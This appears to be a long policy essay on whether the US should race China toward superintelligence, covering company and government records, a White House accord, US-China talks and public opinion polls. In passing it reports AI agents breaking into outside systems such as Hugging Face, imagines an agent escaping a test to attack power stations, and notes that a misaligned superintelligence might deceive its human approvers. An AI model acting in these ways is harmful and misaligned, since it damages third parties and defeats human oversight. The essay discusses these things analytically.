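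### How much safer a leader would have to be

As with countries, racing to put the more careful company in front lowers the total risk only if that company is much safer than its rival. Suppose racing raises the careful company's chance of finishing first from 50 to 80 percent, but the haste adds one percentage point to the risk of extinction whichever company wins. If the careful company's superintelligence would otherwise carry a 10 percent risk and its rival's 12 percent, the better odds cut the total risk by only 0.6 points, so everyone would be safer without the race. If the rival's risk were 30 percent, the better odds would cut the total risk by six points, which is more than the haste adds.

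The companies' records don't show a gap that large between Anthropic and OpenAI. Both have let agents break into outside systems, accepted evaluators and paused for weeks, and both say they can't do much more until rules bind their rivals. The gap between either of them and a developer that took no precautions could be much wider, so keeping the least careful company from leading may still matter.

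Even a clear difference between the companies today might not last until superintelligence. So far, they have worked only with systems that people could still shut down, and they learned from their mistakes because everyone survived. The companies also hire one another's researchers and train their models in broadly similar ways. If those methods fail on a system far more capable than its makers, they will probably fail at whichever company uses them first.

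## The record of governments: how Washington and Beijing have weighed safety against speed

Anthropic and OpenAI say they can't slow down much more until rules bind their rivals, and only governments can make such rules. Many advocates of racing doubt those rules will ever come, because they believe that China is racing to superintelligence and that Washington and Beijing cannot agree to restrain each other. The two governments' conduct is evidence on both points. Their actions deserve more weight than their words, because a president can easily promise victory or caution, while a ban on selling chips costs somebody money.

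### How the race became American policy

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI in November 2024. The journalist Garrison Lovely found the commission's evidence that China was racing to AGI very weak. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) cites the proposal as a sign of growing demand for government help in securing AI research, and claims that Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory. If they have, a crash program would advance both countries' AI work until it fixed its security.

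In March 2025, Eric Schmidt, Alexandr Wang and Dan Hendrycks opposed a "Manhattan Project for AGI" in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They wrote that such a project assumes rivals "will acquiesce to an enduring imbalance or omnicide" rather than try to prevent it, according to Slashdot's *Eric Schmidt Argues Against a 'Manhattan Project for AGI'*.

The White House still made winning its official aim. An executive order in January 2025 committed the United States to "global AI dominance", and the administration titled its AI plan that July *Winning the Race*. AI companies had encouraged this language. In its advice on the plan, OpenAI warned that the race would be "effectively over" if Chinese developers could train on any data while American ones lost the right to use copyrighted work. Anthropic cited competition with China in asking for tighter export controls. Both companies could present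 what they wanted as necessary to win the race, so their warnings are weak evidence of what China was doing.

Both parties shared the fear behind the policy. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) described a belief that American economic and military dominance, and perhaps Western liberal democracy, would "evaporate" if China gained a decisive advantage in AI. Axios thought Donald Trump's response resembled Joe Biden's.

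But in December 2025 Trump announced that the government would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China. Jake Sullivan, Biden's former national security adviser, called the decision "nuts". Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* defended it because strict controls might not work and would shut American suppliers out of the world's largest chip market. That defense assumed that AI progress had plateaued, which the advances of 2026 have disproved. The sale is hard to reconcile with a belief that whoever wins the race will control the world, and makes more sense if the administration saw the race partly as a contest for sales.

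### Trump's answer to the warnings

On September 13, 2026, after a week of public warnings from AI researchers, Trump dismissed the idea that AI could end humanity as one of the "things that won't happen". He put the American lead over China at about a year (Mills, 2026, *Trump AI Safety Fears Dismissed Over China Race*). The same week, he responded to Dario Amodei's call for pacing by declaring that whoever wins AI wins.

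Trump denied that there was a risk of extinction, so his statement is little evidence of what he would do if he came to believe the warnings. It is often taken as the purest form of the winner-first view, but holding that view means accepting such a risk. In the simple expected-value model, someone who puts that risk at zero should race whenever the rival's leadership would be even slightly worse.

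His policy at home followed the same reasoning. In December 2025 he had signed an executive order aimed at curbing state AI laws, though California, Colorado, Connecticut and Illinois continued with theirs. On September 24, before meeting Xi Jinping at the White House, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" The Department of Justice can prosecute someone who uses AI to commit fraud, but prosecution would be no help after a disaster that killed everyone.

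### The White House accord

On September 29, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that it asks of companies training and deploying the most advanced models:

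- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and keep models from breaking into other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who also tests the controls;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

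The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord mentions that Congress or regulators might one day turn the measures into law, but it creates no new legal requirement. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves.

Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. The same day, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An outside auditor and a board committee might have made those warnings harder to ignore. But a company that ignored the auditor too would break only a moral promise. None of the four layers limits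 how quickly a company may build a more capable model.

That day Trump also ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Official American documents now use the term for any AI, including spam filters, so a government statement about the risks of "super intelligence" may not be about AI far more capable than people.

### What Chinese officials say about the danger

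China at first rebuffed the September warnings as "fearmongering", according to The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026). On September 13, the day Trump dismissed them, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on the dangers of AI that did not mention human extinction. Chen worried most about deepfakes, influence operations and "cognitive warfare" that could undermine social stability, and then about cyberattacks that steal personal data.

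Those are the worries one would expect from an official whose job is to protect the party's rule. They suggest that Beijing wants to control AI, but not that it fears losing control of AI the way Evan Hubinger or Paul Christiano does.

A stronger warning came in November, in an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. The essay said that during an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals at odds with what people expect and threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative an outlet. The post cautions that the essay may express the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, that some Chinese readers take the phrase translated as "intelligence explosion" to mean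 a looser "intelligence burst", and that the essay does not call for slowing down.

The contrast between the *Qiushi* and Ministry of State Security essays shows that a Chinese official can now raise the danger of extinction without contradicting the party's most authoritative journal. It doesn't prove that Beijing changed its position in two months, because the essays came from different institutions. The finding matters for any negotiation because Smith argues that the case for safety will fail unless China is frightened too.

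China also plans to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, its economic planning agency said on November 3, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. Binding rules would go further than the American accord. But Chinese regulators already use AI rules to enforce censorship, and a new law could focus on the output of models and the people who misuse them while letting developers build more capable systems as fast as they can.

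### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

The best evidence that China is racing comes from its companies. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea", according to jacquesthibs. This process worried Amodei enough that he called for pacing. If it works, a company could reach superintelligence even if its government never made that a goal.

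Even so, the post's author has the impression that Chinese AI companies have come to believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. Such a company would expect better products and faster research, but wouldn't expect its next model to overpower every army. This is only partly reassuring, because the company might compete just as hard while seeing much less reason for caution.

Chinese companies often release open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and this is evidence against a state-led race for domination. One such model, Alibaba's Qwen, was downloaded three billion times in six months, according to Leavy (2026) in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. A government that hoped to rule the world through a secret lead in AI would probably keep its best models at home. Rapley (2026) takes a similar view in *America and China are stuck in different AI races*. But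 a company that is behind also has a commercial reason to give models away, since it can win users who would otherwise choose the leader, and it might stop once it was ahead.

China's chip purchases are ambiguous too. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China had ordered few H200s while it tried to build up its own chip industry. A country that expected the race to end within a year or two would presumably buy every chip it could, whereas one preparing for decades of competition might accept a few years of slower progress to avoid depending on a rival. Yet Xi made looser chip controls one of his main requests in September, and the US Commerce Department thought it worth restricting Chinese access to chips in foreign data centers. China clearly wants more computing power, but so would any country with a large AI industry.

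A commentary from the Daily Caller News Foundation compares American beliefs about China to the domino theory, which led the United States into Vietnam. Nguyen Co Thach, a former Vietnamese foreign minister, later told Robert McNamara, the wartime defense secretary, that the Vietnamese had resisted China for a thousand years. The commentary argues that Americans are making a similar mistake when they assume that superintelligence is easy to control and that China wants it. The comparison is a useful warning about guessing a rival's motives, as is the Manhattan Project, but it isn't evidence of what Chinese leaders want.

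These facts support a narrower claim than American politicians usually make. China wants to be strong in AI, and some of its companies are pursuing methods that could lead to superintelligence, but there is little public evidence that the Chinese state has made superintelligence its goal or accepted a risk of extinction to get there first. A secret program could exist, and official thinking could change quickly. A leader who read *Qiushi*'s warning might conclude that nobody should set off an intelligence explosion, or that China should be the country to do it.

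### From a dialogue to a hotline

Washington and Beijing first held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under Biden, and resumed them in 2026, while Trump was still rejecting the idea of rules. After Trump visited Beijing in May that year, China's foreign ministry announced that the two leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026), but they signed nothing on AI guardrails. Comparing the two governments' accounts of the summit in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, Liu (2026) finds that both promised "strategic stability" but meant different things by it, with the White House emphasizing practical deals and Beijing a doctrine for relations between great powers.

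The first dialogue under Trump took place in September, when Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York shortly before Xi's state visit. The United States proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. The White House then announced a communication channel for incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet again by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Some people compared the channel to the Cold War hotline. Both governments confirmed the channel and agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

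A hotline between Washington and Beijing could prevent a war that neither wants. Suppose an AI agent escaped from an American company's test and began attacking Chinese power stations. Chinese officials might think the attack was deliberate, and an American official could quickly call to explain what had happened and how to stop the agent. But the two governments have not said which incidents they would report or how much they would reveal. An American official who called to report an out-of-control model would also reveal to China how capable the model was, and perhaps how to copy it.

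The choice of negotiators may limit the talks. According to a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai, the two countries' trade teams do most of the coordination on AI because they meet often and already have a working relationship, and the dialogue is likely to lean toward export controls as a result. Officials whose experience is in trade may also not know what to ask about alignment.

Each side also suspects the other's motives. Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, according to Asia Times (2026). In July China had launched an AI cooperation organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Pakistan, a founding member, told the UN Security Council in September that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". In *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI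 guardrails*, Roytburg (2026) reads this as a criticism of American chip controls. Many Americans suspect that China would use a safety agreement to catch up.

### The joint guardrails

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders where Trump said that the United States opposed global regulation of AI. At the White House the next day, he said that he and Xi had agreed to develop "joint guardrails" for it, as RIA Novosti reported in *Трамп сообщил о договоренности с Си Цзиньпином о мерах безопасности в ИИ* (2026). These positions are compatible, since a president can reject rules from an international body and still make a bargain with one rival. A bargain between the two countries with the most capable models could cover much of the danger. But Trump announced only a plan to develop guardrails and did not say what they would be.

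Bessent described the agreement between Trump and Xi in two ways in an interview that AsiaOne carried in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that the two sides had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version would cover a drone choosing to fire on a single truck, but the second might not. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

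China's account is much vaguer. According to the Xinhua report *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (ed. Xiong, 2026), Xi called for more communication and coordination on AI's security risks and for AI to remain "always" under human control. The report does not mention joint guardrails or military decisions. It lists "super intelligence" alongside farm products and energy as areas where Trump wanted cooperation.

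| Meeting in 2026 | What American officials announced | What Chinese officials announced | What they left undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Practical deals and "strategic stability" | A dialogue between the governments on AI | Who would run the dialogue |
| Washington, September | A channel for AI incidents and another dialogue by November | A dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents | Which incidents count and what each side must report |
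| Shenzhen, November | "Joint guardrails" and human involvement in military decisions | More coordination on AI risks and human control of AI | What the guardrails are, who checks them and which military decisions they cover |

The evidence for the incident channel is stronger than the evidence for the guardrails because both governments described the channel in similar terms. The strongest evidence for the guardrails is what Trump and Bessent said after returning home. Chinese officials may have agreed privately and preferred not to say so publicly, or Trump may have mistaken polite general remarks for a commitment.

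Human control also means different things in these statements. A rule that a person must approve a missile launch reduces the danger of an accidental war. It wouldn't stop a company from training a system that nobody could shut down, and a misaligned superintelligence might deceive the person giving approval. Xi's broader phrase covers these dangers in principle, but it includes no test of control, so each government can declare that its own AI is under control.

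### Talks without a slowdown

People who think cooperation has begun can point to the pace of events. The two governments agreed in May to talk, then held talks and set up a channel in September. In November Trump promised joint rules, only eight weeks after telling the United Nations that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. The Cold War offers some encouragement, since Washington and Moscow set up their hotline shortly before the treaty that banned nuclear tests above ground. CBS News reports that analysts saw no major breakthrough in September but thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

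On a less hopeful reading, neither country has given up any speed. Neither government has announced anything that limits the size of a training run, delays a model or lets one country inspect the other's data centers. Days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its chip controls again. Bessent said afterward that American laboratories must keep their lead, and that the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition". The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) had already reported that Trump turned down closer cooperation about a week after the September summit.

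Both readings are correct about what has happened and differ mainly in their predictions. The record shows that the two governments can cooperate on AI to at least some degree. It hardly tests the claim that matters most to advocates of racing, that neither government would accept a real delay. A government that secretly meant to race would still want a hotline, since a hotline doesn't slow it down and protects it from an accidental war. In a trust dilemma, each country has to believe that the other will hold back, and an agreement that both would sign even if they planned to race gives them little reason to believe it.

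At the UN Security Council in September, Amodei proposed that countries begin with small agreements everyone could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then build ways to verify one another's commitments, and after that a global alert system. Washington and Beijing have started with a limited alert system and have announced no means of verification. Even a modest inspection, such as each country letting the other confirm what one large data center was being used for, would reveal more about their intentions than another promise of human control. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

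### Whether slowing down would help China

Without verification, an American slowdown might help China. Leavy describes two ways to win the race: reaching superintelligence first, or making the open-weight model that everybody else builds on. Leavy argues that Amodei's pacing plan would hurt the United States in both. Inspectors can examine a model inside a laboratory, and its owner can withdraw it, but nobody can recall a model that millions of people have downloaded. Rules for closed models could therefore keep American companies from releasing open ones and leave developing countries to build on Chinese models.

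An incident from the summer gives this some support. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company tried to defend itself with closed American models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, told the Security Council that the company had used an open Chinese model instead. Badly designed precautions can push victims of an AI attack toward Chinese products.

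But losing customers is much less serious than permanent subjection. A Brazilian hospital that runs Qwen on its own computers has not given Beijing control of Brazil, and it can switch models next year. If the United States stands to lose only customers, that loss can't justify much extinction risk. The case for racing despite a serious risk of extinction depends on Leavy's other kind of victory, reaching superintelligence first, and on the belief that China would get there while the United States waited.

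How much an American pause would help China depends on how long the pause lasts and how large the American lead is. If the lead is a year, as Trump says, a two-month pause would use up a sixth of it even if Chinese companies kept going at full speed. If the lead is seven months, the pause would use up more than a quarter. Bessent also thinks Chinese chips are probably many years behind. American officials who believe these estimates have more room for caution than they suggest in their speeches.

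The objection is stronger against a pause of a year or longer that China did not join. Rapley imagines Xi answering an American request to slow down by telling Trump to do something about his own AI if it worries him. Chinese leaders could welcome American restraint, agree that AI must stay under human control and still let Zhipu and Tencent continue. Advocates of pacing would have a good answer if a leading Chinese company delayed a powerful model for fear of losing control of it, or if Beijing ordered such a delay.

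## Surveys and experiments: what people choose between survival and winning

In polls, most Americans prefer careful AI development to fast development, even when the question mentions China. A president who wanted to slow development for a year would have to persuade voters to let China catch up, and many American politicians assume that voters would refuse.

### Safety against speed

The AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research polled 2,140 American adults between September 24 and 28, 2026, soon after AI researchers' public warnings. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent thought AI was developing too quickly and 8 percent too slowly. Among Democrats, 76 percent thought it was too fast, as did 54 percent of Republicans. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) adds that about eight in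 ten adults considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while a little under half said the same about competing with China. Respondents rated each goal separately and did not have to choose between them.

The September warnings may not have changed many minds. In 2024, TIME reported polling by the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a group that favors regulation, in which 82 percent of Americans preferred slowing AI development. That is higher than AP-NORC's 64 percent, but the questions were worded differently, so we can't tell from the two figures whether concern has grown or shrunk.

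Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that promotes American technological leadership, surveyed Americans about AI in 2025. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80 percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9 percent wanted the fastest possible development even if that meant fewer rules. In the same survey, 79 percent said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, so at least 59 percent wanted both the rules and the lead.

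Pollsters who don't mention the tradeoff between survival and winning get answers much closer to the White House's position. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) describes a survey of 2,000 Americans that spring. Seventy-two percent rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or higher on a scale from 0 to 10, and 37 percent gave it a 10. RAND concluded that the public considers AI a race the country must win, but it hadn't asked what people would give up to win.

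AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026) reports a poll of 1,007 likely voters taken on June 10 and 11, 2026. In it, 69 percent preferred that the government review advanced models for serious risks before release, while 19 percent preferred that it focus on helping American companies develop AI quickly. But 71 percent also put keeping AI from America's enemies and preserving the country's strategic advantage ahead of developers' freedom to innovate. These voters seem more willing to restrict companies than to give up the country's lead.

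In the same AIPI poll, support for a temporary ban on building more powerful AI depended on the alternative. When the alternative was no regulation, 63 percent chose the ban, but only 21 percent chose it over mandatory safety measures, which 66 percent preferred. Advocates and opponents of a ban could each accurately quote a result that supports them. The safety measures wouldn't necessarily slow development, since a company could adopt them and keep building as fast as before.

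Opposition to superintelligence itself is common too. Shortly before the November midterms, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported a survey in which over half of American voters opposed companies building it. But *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reported that in September, 1,502 registered voters ranked AI last among 13 issues they cared about, even though half thought it was moving too fast, so a politician who ignored their views on AI might lose few votes.

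### When the question mentions China

In a December 2025 Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters, eight in ten favored careful AI development to manage potential risks to the United States, and two in ten favored rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). In an earlier poll that named no country, 62 percent wanted strict rules even if they slowed innovation, while 20 percent wanted fewer rules (Change Research, *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation*).

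The polls also differed in their samples, dates and wording, so they don't establish that mentioning China makes people more cautious. America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, asked the same people twice. At first, 66 percent preferred policies that limit rapid AI development in the United States and 19 percent preferred policies that allow it. After considering the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI, 50 percent still wanted limits, while support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose to 33 percent.

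| Poll | What the question said about competition | Prefer caution | Prefer speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall, 2025 | Nothing | 80% | 9% |
| Change Research, March 2025 | Competitiveness, with no country named | 62% | 20% |
| AIPI, June 2026 | Foreign competitors, with no country named | 69% | 19% |
| Balara, December 2025 | Staying ahead of countries like China | About 80% | About 20% |
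| America's New Majority Project, first answer | Nothing yet about China's lead | 66% | 19% |
| America's New Majority Project, second answer | The threat of China leading the world in AI | 50% | 33% |

The last two rows are the best evidence in the table that fear of China weakens support for caution, because the same people answered both times. But some of them may have changed their answers because they guessed what the pollster wanted. A comparison group that answered twice without hearing about China would have shown how much of the shift had nothing to do with China.

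An older experiment, reported in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* (2019), did use comparison groups. Researchers told Americans that an AI arms race with China was beginning and randomly assigned some of them to read one of three short news articles. The first urged heavy investment to stay ahead. The second quoted Elon Musk and warned that the race could lead to a catastrophic war. The third gave the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people. All participants then rated how much they agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI, and that it should cooperate with China even if that meant giving up some American advantages.

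Only the article quoting Musk clearly changed opinions, reducing agreement with military investment by 27 percent. The call to stay ahead had little effect, perhaps because everyone had already read that a race was under way. Most people also didn't see investment and cooperation as opposites, since their answers to the two statements were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.05). The experiment concerned weapons and war rather than loss of control, and it predates today's AI systems, but its results suggest that mentioning China won't necessarily make people want to race.

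The most direct question about losing the lead comes from an April 2026 poll of 2,702 registered voters. Swartz reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that a majority preferred stricter rules even if the United States might cede its lead to China. More Republicans favored the rules than opposed them. This is good evidence against the claim that voters would never accept such a risk, though they may change their minds once China is ahead and a rival candidate blames the rules.

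Voters also doubt that China would comply with an agreement to limit AI. In the America's New Majority Project poll, 74 percent did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to do so. But AIPI found that voters favored working with other countries on shared safety standards by 55 to 26 percent, even after hearing the objection that China might carry on without restrictions.

### Opinion in China and elsewhere

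The best international comparison is an experiment from December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, showed each person pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI. The proposals varied in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or companies would be in charge, and whether the rules would be national or international. These features varied independently, so the researchers could estimate how much each affected people's choices.

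Overall, people chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals aimed at innovation. That gap was about four times as large as the gaps for the other two features. The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States and weaker in India. Chinese respondents also chose safety more often, but the difference was too small to rule out chance, although their support for regulating AI was among the highest of the seven countries. They preferred national rules to international ones, while Americans had no clear preference.

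The publics of the two leading AI powers are the least enthusiastic about international rules, which matters for a treaty. But the proposals covered AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, and someone who prefers innovation to safety in an office might feel differently about a system that nobody could shut down.

China Brief's *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* reports a 2024 survey of 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities, some of whom may go on to build or regulate AI. Eighty percent agreed that AI would do more good than harm. That doesn't show that they would accept a serious risk of extinction, since a person can expect a technology to be good on balance and still want strict limits on its most dangerous uses.

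Elsewhere, most respondents to a Public First poll of 18,000 people in 15 countries saw China as ahead of the United States in AI capability, but China trailed on trust (Constantin, 2026, *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*). People who believe that a country they distrust is already winning might support an American race to catch up, or they might want rules for both countries.

### The choice pollsters have not offered

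None of these polls had people weigh a rival's victory against a stated risk of extinction. "Safety" could mean protecting jobs or personal data, and Gallup combined data security and AI safety in one answer option. "Falling behind China" could mean having slightly worse chatbots or living under Beijing's orders. A voter who would accept slightly worse chatbots in exchange for safer products might not accept living under Beijing's orders.

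America's New Majority Project came closer by asking people to compare two dangers. Forty-three percent thought Chinese leadership in AI was a greater risk to American safety than rapid AI development at home. But the question left out how likely either danger was and whether "safety" included human survival.

A better poll could base a question on the first example from the simple expected-value model. An interviewer would describe cooperation and racing with the odds from that example, then raise the extinction risk from racing until the respondent switched to cooperation. A respondent who switched at 8 percent would value a Chinese-led future at 90 percent of an American-led one, while one who switched only at 41 percent would consider Chinese leadership as bad as extinction.

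The answers would still be rough, because few people have thought about what would happen if China led in AI. The pollster could describe a commercial lead to one group and a permanent world dictatorship to another, and let a third group imagine the outcome for itself. That would show whether people who want to win are mostly afraid of China or of permanent tyranny.

### Whether people find extinction uniquely bad

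Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested the moral premise more directly in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, using a version of Derek Parfit's comparison. They asked members of the public to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80 percent of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. People who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. Those who chose the second and third found extinction uniquely bad.

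Schubert and colleagues lowered the figure from Parfit's 99 percent to make recovery more plausible. With the lower figure, extinction would kill well over a billion more people than the lesser catastrophe, which gave participants more reason than in Parfit's example to choose the second difference. Of those who gave the expected ranking, only 23 percent of the British participants and 19 percent of the Americans chose it.

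Other participants read different versions, one about zebras instead of people and another about a catastrophe that left people unable to have children but killed nobody. In a third version, participants were reminded to consider the long-term consequences, including the possibility of a long future if anyone survived. In a fourth, utopian version, survivors would have a very long future without war, crime or depression, even after a catastrophe that killed 80 percent of people. The British sample had 1,251 participants in total, and the American sample had 855. The researchers also gave the original and utopian versions to 196 Oxford students and to 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause.

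| Version | British sample | American sample | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Loss of fertility | 47% | 29% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Reminder about the long term | 50% | 39% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Utopian future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The figures are the share of participants who found extinction uniquely bad, counting only those who ranked the outcomes as expected. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people usually focus on the victims and forget about the lost future. The results support this fairly well, though the American result for loss of fertility could be due to chance. Because the reminder directed participants' attention to the long term, some may also have changed their answers to please the researchers.

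Without any prompting, 86 percent of people who campaign against existential risk accepted Parfit's reason for putting survival first, but fewer than a quarter of the general public did. Someone who cares only about immediate deaths can still put survival ahead of winning, because an AI that killed everyone would kill more than eight billion people, while a rival's victory might kill few or none.

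The utopian version is also useful to people who worry about who builds advanced AI first. If extinction seems worse when the future it prevents would be wonderful, it should seem less bad when that future would be miserable. In a separate survey of 183 Americans, people who expected a better future judged extinction to be worse, with a correlation of 0.51. No version described survivors living under a permanent dictatorship, which would be the obvious one to test next for the dispute over AI.

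### How likely extinction would have to be

In a later study, *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), the median American thought extinction would have to be 30 percent likely this century for preventing it to become society's very highest priority. The median Chinese participant said 40 percent. Their median estimates of the actual likelihood were 5 percent and 15 percent, respectively. The samples were small, with 185 Americans and 143 Chinese, and the difference between the countries could be due to chance.

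These thresholds are the closest thing to a public statement of how much extinction risk is too much, but they don't show how much danger people would let a government impose. The question asked what deserved the most attention, and it covered every possible cause of extinction. Someone who would put healthcare ahead of a 20 percent extinction risk could still oppose creating a 20 percent risk to beat China.

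The thresholds also moved easily. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, Coleman and colleagues first asked half of them how likely the death of everyone in a city of a million would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. That group's median threshold for human extinction was 9.5 percent, compared with 20 percent in the other group. But they were no more willing to move resources from issues such as healthcare and education to reducing extinction risk. A 10-to-15-minute lesson in expected value didn't change people's priorities either.

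Answers about priorities also depend on how the question is asked. When the researchers asked about extinction on its own, 63 percent of Americans agreed that reducing the risk should be the very highest priority of governments and society. When another group ranked it among eight issues, it came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. Few people seem to hold anything close to an absolute survival-first view once they have to compare extinction with other concerns. They might still care much more about survival than about beating China, which wasn't on the list.

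### Officials and role-players

A few senior officials would probably decide whether to race, and their views may differ from the public's. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with high incomes, advanced education and managerial or professional jobs favored safety over innovation less strongly than others.

Between April and July 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology surveyed 111 people, including former under secretaries, retired generals and serving American government officials. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) reports that over half said the risk of a catastrophe from losing control of AI was at or above the level they found acceptable. That includes people who thought the risk was just tolerable, so the result doesn't show that most wanted to slow down. The survey also closed before OpenAI's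 agents attacked Hugging Face.

Role-playing exercises show how people behave when they face a rival. In Intelligence Rising, players act as governments and AI companies over several rounds of imagined AI development. In a 2024 paper based on 43 games over four years, the game's facilitators described races that destabilized play and international agreements that formed but often proved fragile. This suggests that people who want to cooperate can still struggle to do so once they have to watch one another. The facilitators' observations don't measure how often players chose speed over safety.

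Even a precise rate would depend on the rules, because designers decide how much a precaution slows a team down and how likely a reckless project is to end in disaster. Players face no real consequences, so they may take a risk just to see what happens. Experts who volunteer for an exercise about AI have usually thought more about its dangers than a typical cabinet minister has, and they don't have to satisfy voters, generals and donors as a real minister would. The exercises are more useful for finding mistakes, such as an agreement that nobody can verify, than for predicting what a president would do.

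### What consent would require

A poll in which a large majority favored racing wouldn't prove that racing was right. It also wouldn't overcome Jonathan Schell's objection about consent, because answering a poll doesn't authorize anyone to act.

Informed consent would require the government to publish its best estimates of the risk from racing and from the most promising alternative, and to explain why experts disagree. The government would also have to reveal enough about secret AI systems for voters to judge those estimates. After an election in which candidates defended their positions, a legislature could vote on a specific program with a specific limit on the risk. It would need to vote again before each large increase in capability, because voters could not withdraw their consent after people lost control of a superintelligence.

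Even a fair vote would leave some people bearing a risk they had voted against. Democracies often impose smaller risks on outvoted minorities, for example by building airports, but people can move away from an airport. An American vote would also exclude everyone in other countries. Many of those countries don't hold free elections, so a treaty with their governments wouldn't necessarily mean that their people had consented. No government could ask the children who would live longest with the result.
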